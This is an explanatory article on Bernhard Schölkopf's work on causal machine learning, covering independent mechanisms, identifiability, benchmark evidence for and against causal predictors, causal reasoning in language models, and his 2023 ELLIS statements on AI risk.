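# Bernhard Schölkopf on causal learning, generalization and AI risk

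## From pattern recognition to causal models, 1990s to 2021

Bernhard Schölkopf (born 1968 in Stuttgart) is a German computer scientist and a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. He works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs derive their rules from data. He became known for methods of finding statistical patterns. He later argued that a system that must work under changed conditions also needs a model of what causes what. He made that argument most fully in a 2021 review article written with six colleagues. Since 2023 he has also joined others in public statements about the risks of AI.

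Schölkopf studied mathematics in London and physics in Tübingen, and took a doctorate in computer science at the Technical University of Berlin in 1997. His main adviser, according to his institute web page, *Bernhard Schölkopf*, was Vladimir Vapnik of AT&T Bell Laboratories, a founder of statistical learning theory. His thesis was about the support vector machine, an algorithm that separates two classes of examples with the widest possible margin. It is the best known of the kernel methods, which use a measure of similarity between pairs of data points (the kernel) and can therefore draw a straight boundary in a space of very many dimensions without computing coordinates there. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), Schölkopf worked at a German research centre, at Microsoft Research in Cambridge and at a New York biotech start-up before he became a Max Planck director in 2001, first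 for biological cybernetics and from 2011 at his present institute. He described his turn to causality in an interview with the Causal Bandits Podcast, *From Physics to Causal AI & Back*. At a conference in California he heard Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who pioneered the mathematical treatment of causal inference, and was "quite blown away", but he continued to work on kernels. Some years later a student kept pressing Dominik Janzing, an old friend of Schölkopf's who was then a quantum information theorist, to supervise work on causality. Schölkopf and Janzing supervised the student together and soon became absorbed in the subject themselves. With Jonas Peters they wrote the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* (2017). Schölkopf also co-founded ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of machine learning researchers. He was its president until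 2024 and has directed the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen since July 2023. In November 2026 the Order Pour le Mérite, a German order for scientists and artists, elected him a member, as Südwest Presse reported in *Tübinger Informatiker ausgezeichnet*.

### What i.i.d. data guarantee

Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each data point comes independently from one unchanging probability distribution. Much of learning theory rests on this assumption. Take a program that sorts photographs into two classes. Anyone can count its mistakes on the training photographs. What a user cares about is its expected error on new ones, and nobody can compute that, because nobody knows the distribution the photographs come from. Vapnik's theory gets around the problem with a bound. In the version that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) give in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, the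 following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every classifier f in the chosen class:

expected error(f) ≤ training error(f) + √( [h(log(2m/h) + 1) + log(4/δ)] / m )

Here m is the number of training examples and h is the capacity of the class, meaning the largest number of points that its members can split into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four, so h = 3. If δ is 0.05, the square root is about 0.45 with 100 examples, which is nearly useless, and about 0.06 with 10,000. So a low training error on plenty of data is evidence of a low error later. The theorem's proof needs i.i.d. data, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" without them.

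A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In the standard example, a classifier is trained on photographs in which the cows stand in meadows. It can score well by relying partly on the grass, and may then miss a cow on a beach. Performing well after a shift is called out-of-distribution generalization, and the bound above does not cover it.

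Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, used a web shop to explain what a purely statistical description leaves out. Alice is looking for a laptop rucksack, and the shop recommends that she also buy a laptop, which is odd because she probably has one already. The two purchases go together in the sales data, and learning about either one reduces our uncertainty about the other by exactly the same amount, so the statistics contain no causal direction. The direction comes from the process behind the sales, in which people want a laptop rucksack because they own a laptop.

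A recommendation is an intervention, an action that sets a variable or changes how its value is determined. Pearl's notation distinguishes intervening from observing. P(laptop | rucksack) is the share of laptop owners among people who bought a rucksack, which is high. P(laptop | do(rucksack)) is the share among people who were handed a rucksack, which is no higher than in the general population. Schölkopf makes the same point in his lecture slides, *Causality*, using his own course as an example. The probability that a participant gets a paper into NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, differs from the probability that someone made to attend would get one in.

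Counterfactual questions go further than questions about interventions because they concern a particular case whose outcome has already occurred. "How would the risk of heart failure change if we persuaded patients to exercise?" is about an intervention. "Would this patient, who had heart failure, have escaped it by starting to exercise a year earlier?" is a counterfactual, and answering it requires holding everything else about that patient fixed.

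### Ranking models by the questions they answer

The article that put these ideas together for a machine learning audience came out in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in May 2021. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Causal Representation Learning*, reviewed existing work and reported no new experiments of their own. Besides Francesco Locatello the co-authors were Stefan Bauer, Nan Rosemary Ke, Nal Kalchbrenner, Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio. They begin by ranking four kinds of model, with a question mark where no general answer is available:

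| What the model can do | Statistical | Causal graphical | Structural causal | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict on i.i.d. data | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Predict after a shift or intervention | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Answer counterfactuals | no | no | yes | yes |
| Give insight into the physics | no | ? | ? | yes |
| Be learned from data | yes | ? | ? | ? |

Physical models, at the top of the ranking, are usually differential equations. An equation of the form dx/dt = f(x) implies x(t + dt) = x(t) + dt · f(x(t)), which shows which components of x now determine which components a moment later. If the equations describe the real physical mechanisms, these dependencies are the causal structure. But somebody usually has to think of such equations. A statistical model needs only data, but its predictions hold only as long as the conditions stay fixed. Causal models are meant as a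 compromise. They should predict the effects of interventions and be obtainable largely from data plus some generic assumptions. The question marks in the last row show how much of this was still a hope in 2021.

A structural causal model consists of one line for each variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),  i = 1, …, n

Xᵢ is the i-th of n variables, for example whether a customer buys a rucksack. PAᵢ stands for its parents, the other variables that directly cause it (here, owning a laptop). Uᵢ is a noise term for every influence the model leaves out, such as taste or a broken zip on the old bag. The function fᵢ is deterministic and computes Xᵢ from the parents and the noise. The sign := marks an assignment, as in a computer program. The right side produces the left, and the two sides can't be swapped as they could in an equation. If we draw an arrow from each parent to its child, we get a graph,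 which must have no loops.

An intervention replaces one line of the program and leaves the others unchanged. To hand out rucksacks, we set the rucksack line to "yes" and run the program again. The laptop line is unaffected because it does not mention rucksacks. To compute a counterfactual, we infer the noise terms' values from the observed case, keep them fixed, change a line, and recompute. A causal graphical model has the arrows and the conditional probabilities but no explicit noise terms, so it scores "no" on counterfactuals.

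Two assumptions here are that the graph has no loops and that the noise terms are statistically independent of one another. The second is based on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that whenever two quantities are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or a third causes both. Dependent noise terms would therefore mean that the model had left out a common cause. Observation alone may not show which of Reichenbach's explanations is correct. Across Europe, for example, the number of storks correlates with the human birth rate. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and without further assumptions all three explanations fit the data on the two variables equally well. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give another example, in which the activity of two genes has the same correlation with a bodily trait. Knocking out the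 gene that causes the trait reduces it, while knocking out the gene that only shares a cause with the trait has no effect on it.

Given the graph and the independent noise, the next step is pure derivation. The joint distribution of all the variables splits into one factor per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × P(X₂ | PA₂) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ)

This is the causal factorization. Each factor P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ) is a causal mechanism, the process that produces a variable from its causes, written as a conditional distribution. The same joint distribution can be factored in many other ways, all equally correct on i.i.d. data, but in this one each factor corresponds to an equation in the structural causal model.

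### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

To explain why the causal factors should behave better than the others when conditions change, Schölkopf and colleagues need a further assumption about the world. This is the independent causal mechanisms principle, which states that the mechanisms of a system "do not inform or influence each other." If we change one mechanism, the others stay as they were, and we learn nothing about the others from knowing one. The variables themselves may still depend on each other heavily, but the processes connecting them are supposed to be separate.

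The idea goes back at least to the 1940s, when the economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed that one structural equation can be changed while the others stay intact. Herbert Simon treated invariance under the right intervention as the sign of the true causal order. Human vision seems to rely on a similar assumption, that an object does not depend on where we stand or how the light falls. Optical illusions arise when somebody arranges things to violate this assumption.

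Following earlier work, the 2021 article uses data compression to define the second part of the principle, that one mechanism carries no information about another. If each mechanism is written as a string of bits, two mechanisms are independent when compressing the strings together saves no space over compressing them separately. Nobody can apply this definition directly, because no algorithm computes the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary string. Later work looked for a statistical version, and *Do Finetti* (2024) builds on one for exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information.

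The altitude A and average yearly temperature T of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland illustrate the principle. Altitude affects temperature, but heating a town does not change its altitude. The causal factorization is therefore P(A) × P(T | A). The second factor represents the physics of the atmosphere, so it should be nearly the same in both countries even though their stations lie at different heights.

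Invented numbers show what this buys. Suppose that in two countries

T = 15 − 6.5A + noise,

with A in kilometres, T in °C and a noise term of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first country altitude follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2; in the second the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5. Predicting temperature from altitude works identically in both. For a station at 1 km the best guess is 8.5 °C wherever it stands.

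The reverse problem is to guess the altitude of a station that reports 8.5 °C. The best guess starts from the country's mean altitude and adds the covariance of A and T, divided by the variance of T, times the difference between the reading and the country's mean temperature. In the first country the covariance is −6.5 × 0.2² = −0.26, the variance of T is 6.5² × 0.2² + 1 = 2.69 and the mean temperature is 11.75, so the guess is 0.5 + (−0.26 / 2.69) × (8.5 − 11.75), or about 0.81 km. In the second country it is 1.5 + (−1.625 / 11.5625) × (8.5 − 5.25), or about 1.04 km. The physics and the reading are the same in both countries, but the guesses differ by more than 200 metres. Where stations at 1 km are rare, a reading of 8.5 °C more likely comes from a lower station that happens to be cold for its height. A program that learned the first country's rule and applied it in the second would put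 a station with the second country's average temperature at 1.13 km, when such stations lie at 1.5 km on average.

It is instructive to list every number one needs to describe the two countries completely:

| Factor | Quantity | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) | mean, standard deviation (km) | 0.5, 0.2 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| P(T given A) | intercept, slope, noise | 15, −6.5, 1 | 15, −6.5, 1 |
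| P(T) | mean, standard deviation (°C) | 11.75, 1.64 | 5.25, 3.40 |
| P(A given T) | intercept, slope, noise | 1.64, −0.097, 0.12 | 2.24, −0.141, 0.15 |

Either pair of factors describes the data perfectly, but only two of the five numbers in the causal pair change between the countries, while all five change in the reversed pair. Someone who has the causal pair for the first country therefore needs to measure only altitudes in the second to update it, and can then also compute the correct rule for guessing altitude from temperature there.

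The model also supports counterfactuals. A station at 1 km that reports 9.5 °C has a noise term of +1. If it had stood at 2 km with everything else unchanged, it would have reported 15 − 13 + 1 = 3 °C, whereas the average station at 2 km reports 2 °C.

The example is not evidence for the principle, because it assumes that the equation for T is the same in both countries. With real stations, the invariance depends on what the model includes. It would fail between Norway and Spain unless the model included latitude as a cause of temperature. Even if a mechanism is invariant, data from one place may not be enough to learn it. The first country has hardly any stations above 1.1 km, while nearly four fifths of those in the second are higher than that. A learner that did not know the relation was linear would have little data for estimating temperatures above that height.

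More generally, the principle may fail wherever design or evolution has tuned the parts of a system to one another.

The last ingredient is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that a small change in a distribution usually comes from a change in only a few mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a finger that pushes a cube off its support. The only causal change is the finger's position, from which the fall follows, but many pixels change in a photograph of the scene. They present the hypothesis once as a consequence of the independence principle and once as merely consistent with it, and the second is the safer reading. The principle implies that changing one mechanism does not change the others, but it does not limit how many may change at the same time for separate reasons. A hospital that buys a new scanner, takes over a neighbouring district and rewrites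 its referral rules in the same month has changed three mechanisms independently. How often such changes coincide is an empirical question, and the hypothesis is hard to refute with a single case because it is stated with words such as "tend to" and "usually".

If both hold, a learner whose knowledge is stored in modules that match the mechanisms of the world need relearn only the few modules whose mechanisms have changed after a shift. It should need fewer examples to do so than a learner whose knowledge is spread over factors that all change together. The authors compare this with how the visual system copes with daylight, where correcting for brightness once makes more sense than building a separate face recognizer for every kind of light. Instead of assuming i.i.d. data, they want to assume only that the new data involve mostly the same mechanisms as the old. But the claim that such a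 learner needs fewer examples is a plausible inference rather than a theorem, and it makes the large assumption that the learner has somehow acquired the right modules.

Schölkopf and colleagues consider the objection that one huge model could be trained on data from so many situations that it has seen every kind of intervention. They concede that bigger models trained on more data often beat the benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalization, at least in the short term. But they reply that nobody can check beforehand whether the data are diverse enough, and that if they are not, the error on an unseen shift can be arbitrarily large. They add that where the causal assumptions are true, a learner that uses them should do better than one that does not. Both points are reasonable, but the first concerns the worst case, and engineers mostly care about the typical case. They also leave open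 whether causal models beat purely statistical ones on real problems, listing "compelling evidence" of this as a task for future research. Later proofs and experiments have tried to supply that evidence.

### Finding the variables

The weather station data had two labelled columns, altitude and temperature. Most work on causality begins this way, with variables already chosen and measured. A camera, however, records a grid of pixels, and no single pixel is a cause of anything of interest. Schölkopf and his co-authors therefore call causal representation learning the central problem, by which they mean discovering, from raw data such as pixels, the variables between which causal relations hold. In the article's notation the observed image is X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where S₁ to Sₙ are the hidden causal variables (such as the positions of the finger and the cube) and G is the unknown and usually very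 complicated process that turns them into an image. The learner observes only X and has to recover from it the S's, the arrows between them and the mechanisms.

With i.i.d. data alone the task has no unique solution, because infinitely many sets of hidden variables would produce the same distribution of images. Looking for statistically independent variables, as much earlier work had done, does not help either. Forks and knives tend to appear together on tables, but one would still want to represent them as two things. Changes that break the i.i.d. assumption can help. Schölkopf told the Causal Bandits Podcast that nobody tells us in advance which pixels belong to one object, but we get a hint if somebody moves the object, the lamp or the camera. Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, such a change looks small when the variables are well chosen. The variables a learner can tell apart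 therefore depend on which changes it has seen.

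## Testing the claim that generalization needs causality, 2012 to 2026

One consequence of the independence principle can be checked without first discovering hidden variables. It concerns semi-supervised learning, in which a program gets a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that whether the unlabelled examples help depends on the causal direction between the input X and the quantity Y to be predicted.

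Suppose X causes Y. Then P(X) should carry no information about P(Y | X), and extra inputs are useless. The altitudes of another thousand weather stations, without their temperatures, do not tell us how fast the air cools with height. In anticausal learning the program predicts a cause from its effect. Reading handwritten digits is an example, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The distribution of the images is then a mixture,

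P(X) = Σ P(X | y) P(y), summed over the digits y,

and images of the same digit tend to lie close together. Unlabelled images show where the clusters are, after which a few labels are enough to name them.

To check this, the authors sorted the data sets from three published studies by causal direction and looked at where unlabelled data had helped. They ran no new experiments. They grouped data sets in which a hidden common cause affects both X and Y with the anticausal ones, because the principle allows unlabelled data to help in both cases.

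| Published study | Causal data sets | Anticausal or confounded data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, 8 data sets, 11 methods | no significant gain on the only one | gains on most |
| Classification, 26 data sets, one method | no significant gain on 3 | gains on several |
| Regression, 31 data sets, one method | usually little gain on 9 (p = 0.6523) | lower error on all 7 (p = 0.0156) |

The p-value of 0.0156 is 2/2⁷, the smallest that a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven data sets, so the anticausal result is as strong as it could be. The evidence for the causal half of the prediction is weaker, because finding no gain in only 13 data sets does not prove that there is none. The authors also decided the causal directions themselves and called their classification of the first two collections subjective, though they sorted the regression data before analysing them.

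Later work extended the idea. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen mention similar results in language processing. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) covers problems with both kinds of input, such as a diagnosis based on risk factors (causes) and test results (effects). In these problems, the useful information in unlabelled data is how the effects depend on the causes. In the simulations of *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025), extra data on causes made no difference to a learner whose prior treated cause and mechanism as unrelated, and slowed a learner whose prior linked the two. These results support the independence principle, but they provide little evidence about distribution shift, since the labelled and unlabelled data came from the same distribution.

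### Removing instrument errors from Kepler data

Schölkopf also used a causal model to help astronomers look for planets. The Kepler space telescope recorded the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. A planet the size of the Earth dims a star like the Sun by less than a hundredth of one per cent, and small changes in the telescope's pointing can easily hide that. Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Confounding by Half-Sibling Regression*, write the measured brightness as Y = Q + f(N), where Q is the star's own brightness and N is the state of the telescope. X stands for the measured brightness of other stars, which also depends on N. The method predicts Y from X and subtracts the prediction:

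Y − E[Y | X] = Q − E[Q] + (f(N) − E[f(N) | X])

The term in brackets is the remaining error, which is zero if the other stars reveal the telescope's effect completely. The step needs Q to be independent of X, and causal knowledge supports this assumption. The stars are light years apart and do not influence one another, so whatever their readings share must come from the instrument. Foreman-Mackey and colleagues (2015) used a related idea to search data from K2, the telescope's second mission, and reported 36 planet candidates. One of them, K2-18b, later became one of the most studied planets outside the solar system.

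This is a success for causal reasoning, but people supplied the causal graph, and the program did not have to handle new conditions.

### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, used a proof to address the general claim, asking whether an agent could adapt to new conditions without any causal knowledge. In their setting, the agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. Its regret δ is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. The environment then changes through local interventions or random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as setting it to a constant or adding 5 to it. The agent is told what has changed but gets no further training.

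If the agent has zero regret after every such change, its decisions determine the whole causal graph of the variables that affect its utility, together with their probabilities. If the regret is small, they determine an approximate model, which may lack the weaker causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes.

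The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches decisions. For example, suppose a program must decide whether to treat a patient it has no observations of. Treatment gains 1 if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not. We want to know q, the probability of illness for someone exposed to a certain chemical. We tell the program that with probability p the patient has been made ill, and that otherwise the patient has been exposed. Treatment is the better choice if p + (1 − p)q > ½. If the program starts treating at p = 0.375, then q = (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2. If we repeat this with unexposed patients and the switch comes at p = 0.444, their risk is about 0.1. We have learned from the program's choices alone that the chemical doubles the risk.

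The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The decision must not influence the environment variables on which the utility depends. This covers diagnosis and classification but not a robot or a game, though Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended.
- Some shift must change which decision is best.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely tuned cases where a variable's effects cancel out.
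- The agent must do well after interventions on every environment variable, including those it can't observe.

No one has shown that a practical system meets the last condition. A system that copes with fewer shifts may need only part of the causal model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends this idea, suggesting that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge. For instance, an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead does not need to know how likely its actions are to lead from one state to another.

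The theorem supports Schölkopf's view that robust behaviour requires causal knowledge, but not the further view that engineers must build causal structure in. The proof does not depend on how the agent was trained, so a huge network trained on sufficiently varied data would count as having learned a causal model if it met the regret bound. I.i.d. data alone would generally not be enough, because they often do not determine the causal direction.

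### When data reveal the hidden variables

A learner that has to find the causal variables itself needs data that determine them. The variables are called identifiable if the data do so under stated assumptions, up to harmless relabelling or rescaling. In a disentangled representation, each coordinate stands for one factor, such as an object's position or its colour. Locatello, Bauer, Schölkopf and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that unlabelled i.i.d. data leave these hidden factors ambiguous, even when the factors are independent of one another.

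Suppose, for example, that z₁ and z₂ are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution. Any process that makes images from the first pair can be rewritten to make the same images from the second, so more images won't show which pair produced them. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels.

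Proofs since then have used data from several environments. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, assumed that the causal relations are linear and that the observations are linear combinations of the hidden variables. Under these assumptions, one intervention on each hidden variable is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), again with Schölkopf, dropped the linearity assumptions in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*. For an arbitrary number of variables, their guarantee requires two different interventions on each one, so ten hidden variables require twenty interventional data sets. The learner doesn't need to know which variable each pair of interventions targets. But each intervention must cut its variable off from its usual causes,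 and the observations must determine all the hidden variables, which fails when one object hides another from view.

These proofs assume unlimited data. A biologist who can switch off genes one at a time might come close to meeting their conditions, but photographs from the web are not sorted by intervention.

### Benchmarks where plain training wins

The evidence against causal methods comes mostly from benchmarks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image collections, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Each algorithm was trained on all but one of a collection's domains and tested on the one left out. The baseline, empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average training error. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which is motivated by causality, looks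 for features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. The hope is that these features reflect causes.

After 45,900 training runs, the baseline averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, IRM averaged 66.0%, and the best of the nine methods averaged 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had helped invent IRM, which makes their result more credible.

The exception was Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits in which colour is a misleading clue whose relation to the label changes between domains. IRM scored 70.2% and the baseline 58.5%, but only when the researchers chose the settings using data from the test domain. With settings chosen on the training domains, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. So IRM can help with the problem it was designed for if researchers have test-domain data, which the method is supposed to do without. In the other six collections, it is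 mostly the look of the images that changes between domains, and the relation between image and label probably stays the same. Salaudeen et al. (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark tests causal representations only if misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker after the shift.

Nastl and Hardt, both at Schölkopf's institute, tested the idea more directly in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They took 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education and politics, and used published research to decide which features are causes of the target. For diabetes, they classed four of the 25 features as causal, including education and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features added some, such as obesity and diet, that may be both causes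 and consequences of the disease. They classed six features, such as high blood pressure, as effects. They then trained about 42,000 models and compared them on new domains.

Models with all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, on all 16 tasks in both the old and new domains. On 7 tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. Their accuracy fell less than that of the full models on only one task, hospital mortality, where they had also just predicted the most common answer. Adding effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains on all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it. IRM and similar methods did not beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

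They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. A few subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, ASSISTments, where the program predicts whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

### Worst cases and mild shifts

Nastl and Hardt do not think they have refuted the theory, because it is about the worst case. Under its assumptions, the causal predictor minimizes the largest expected error over all interventions on the features, however extreme. It can still have a higher error than another predictor after every mild shift. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), a study of intensive-care data, proves the worst-case guarantee for the version of its model that uses only causal variables,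 but the version that uses all variables predicted better.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, have an example in which one can compute where the advantage changes sides. A disease score Y has two causes and two symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise,  X₃ = Y + noise,  X₄ = Y + noise

All noise terms are independent and have variance 1, so X₁ + X₂, X₃ and X₄ are equally good estimates of Y. Averaging the three reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 1/3. Suppose that in a new population X₁, X₂ and X₃ each get an additional shift of size t, while the mechanism of X₄ stays the same. The shifts in the causes X₁ and X₂ do no harm, because Y changes with them. The shift in X₃ moves the average by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the error.

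| Features used | Error at t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 4.33 |

Using all the features works best up to t ≈ 1.22 and still works better than using only the causes until t ≈ 2.45, beyond which its error grows without limit. The causes alone are never the best choice here, because the stable symptom is also informative. The useful distinction is between stable and unstable features, and some stable features are not causes.

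In practice nobody knows t beforehand, so one must choose between candidate models using labelled examples from the new population. Kostin and colleagues show that this takes on the order of 1/Δ examples, where Δ is the difference between the candidates' errors, plus a minimum that depends on the number of features. They also prove that with far fewer than 1/Δ examples no algorithm can reliably exploit the better candidate. A severe shift makes Δ large, so one needs fewer examples to benefit from causal knowledge. But the candidates may be hard to find. In an experiment on the activity of ten genes, the standard test for invariant sets of features accepted none, and the researchers had to consider all 512 possible subsets.

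*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) raises a different objection to the 16-task study. Several features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal changed their relation to the target between domains. The paper concludes that the theory's assumptions did not hold, so the study did not test the theory. That is fair, but it does not help someone who wants to use the theory. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists expect causal effects to vary. Smaller classes, for example, seem to have improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

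The data do not decide between the two readings. They show that predicting from causes alone reduces accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, but those benchmarks contain no extreme shifts, so they cannot test a guarantee about them. Such shifts do occur. Nastl and Hardt mention the prediction of deaths from pneumonia, where hospital data made asthma look protective because doctors had given asthmatic patients more intensive care. A program that used this pattern to send people home would be dangerous. Still, these are only a few clinical examples, and Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on advocates of causal methods to supply real benchmark data on which those methods succeed.

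### Language models and unfamiliar environments

Schölkopf conceded part of this in his 2024 interview with the Causal Bandits Podcast, where he said that AI researchers had sometimes been "a little bit too fast" in dismissing correlational learning, and that current systems show how far it can go. He told his colleagues that they needed compelling applications to convince everyone else. His main remaining objection to purely statistical systems was the amount of resources they need. Animals have finite data and finite brains, so they have to reuse what they have learned, whereas engineers can "just make the system bigger and bigger." This is weaker than the claim that such systems cannot generalize, and easier to defend.

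He had by then co-authored two tests of causal reasoning in language models. CLadder, by Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on associations, interventions and counterfactuals, each with the facts needed to calculate the answer. GPT-4, then the leading model, got 62% right, and 70% when a prompt led it through the calculation. Guessing would give about 50%. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, in which a model is told which variables are correlated and must decide whether a causal claim follows. The 17 models tested did little better than chance. Further training brought high scores, but these dropped when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions, as one would expect if the models had learned the wording of the i.i.d. training examples.

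Later work has improved on these results. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, found that models trained to reason step by step did much better on Corr2Cause, and better still when prompts divided the problem into stages. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) describes training a language model on structural causal models written as computer code with meaningless variable names. The language model improved on causal models it had not seen. The improvement carried over to medical variables and to questions in ordinary language, so changing the names and wording did not undo the learning here. Both sides can cite this result, since causal training data helped but the learner was an ordinary language model.

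ARC-AGI-3 seems to test Schölkopf's diagnosis more directly. It is a set of interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In the interview, Schölkopf had called most of AI's impressive achievements "large scale pattern recognition," and a pattern recognizer ought to struggle in these environments.

Even a high score does not show that a model has learned causal structure, because different methods can earn the same points. A player that presses a button and watches what happens is intervening, which gives it data to build a causal model as it plays. But it could also succeed by recognizing a resemblance to games it met in training, or by trying many sequences of moves and keeping those that work. The theorem of Richens and Everitt does not rule out these other explanations. It doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's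 actions change the environment, as they do in a game, and it requires low regret after every possible intervention, which is a much stronger condition than success in a set of games.

Researchers could learn more by changing a single rule of an environment after the model has mastered it. If the model has organized its knowledge by mechanism, it should need to relearn only that rule and should still predict everything else correctly. Researchers can also intervene inside a network. Richens and Everitt cite work on a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had formed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position, even for positions outside the training distribution.

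## Public statements on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks the debate about what language models can do had become a public one about whether they are dangerous. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May many AI researchers and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, who had written the 2021 review with Schölkopf, signed both.

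Schölkopf was then president of ELLIS, whose board replied on 12 June with *Our view on the global conversation about the societal risks of AI* (2023). In the same month, he and six other board members signed a longer article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. Both texts are joint work, and the board said it did not claim to speak for all of ELLIS.

The article's seven signatories divide AI into three levels. Narrow AI performs particular tasks, often better than people. General AI would match human intelligence over a wide range of tasks, and their definition also mentions consciousness. Super AI would surpass people at everything. They class every existing system, including ChatGPT, as narrow and regard the other two levels as hypothetical.

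The signatories then list ten harms that should have priority. Some concern what the systems produce: manipulation of opinion and elections, discrimination, invented content, and mistakes that outsiders can provoke. Others concern how companies build them: the use of people's data without consent or payment, underpaid annotators in developing countries, and data centres with a huge carbon footprint. The rest are secrecy, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. The signatories contrast these harms with the "remote possibility" of an uncontrolled superintelligence. They also compare that possibility with the situation of the 3.6 billion people who are highly vulnerable to climate change, the roughly one billion who live on less than a dollar a day and the two billion affected by conflict. They conclude that focusing on a hypothetical existential risk draws attention away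 from the documented harms and spreads needless panic.

They concede that future developments are hard to predict and say it is not their place to tell people not to worry about "the more exotic risks". The board's statement is milder still. The board grants that the open letters raised some relevant concerns and that nobody can guarantee the apocalyptic visions are impossible, and it says only that dwelling on them "may" divert attention.

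The comparison with poverty and war is a weaker argument than it seems. Super AI did not cause either, but neither did biased hiring software, so the same reasoning would also lower the priority of several of the ten harms. A remote possibility can also deserve a lot of effort if the damage would be large enough, which is why governments prepare for pandemics in years without one. The signatories give no probability, but in a survey of machine learning researchers published in 2018, the median answer for outcomes as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent. Someone who finds the future hard to predict has little reason to be sure that the true figure is much lower. The better argument for putting present harms first is that we know whom they affect and, in many cases, what would reduce them.

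### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The claim about diverted attention is empirical, and it was common in 2023. *Nature* made it in an editorial that month, and *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on risk assessment, quotes the editorial's view that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. Häggström (2024), a mathematician at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, discusses the dispute from the other side in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He works on existential risk and states his sympathies openly. He had expected each camp to accuse the other of diverting attention, but found that such complaints come overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms.

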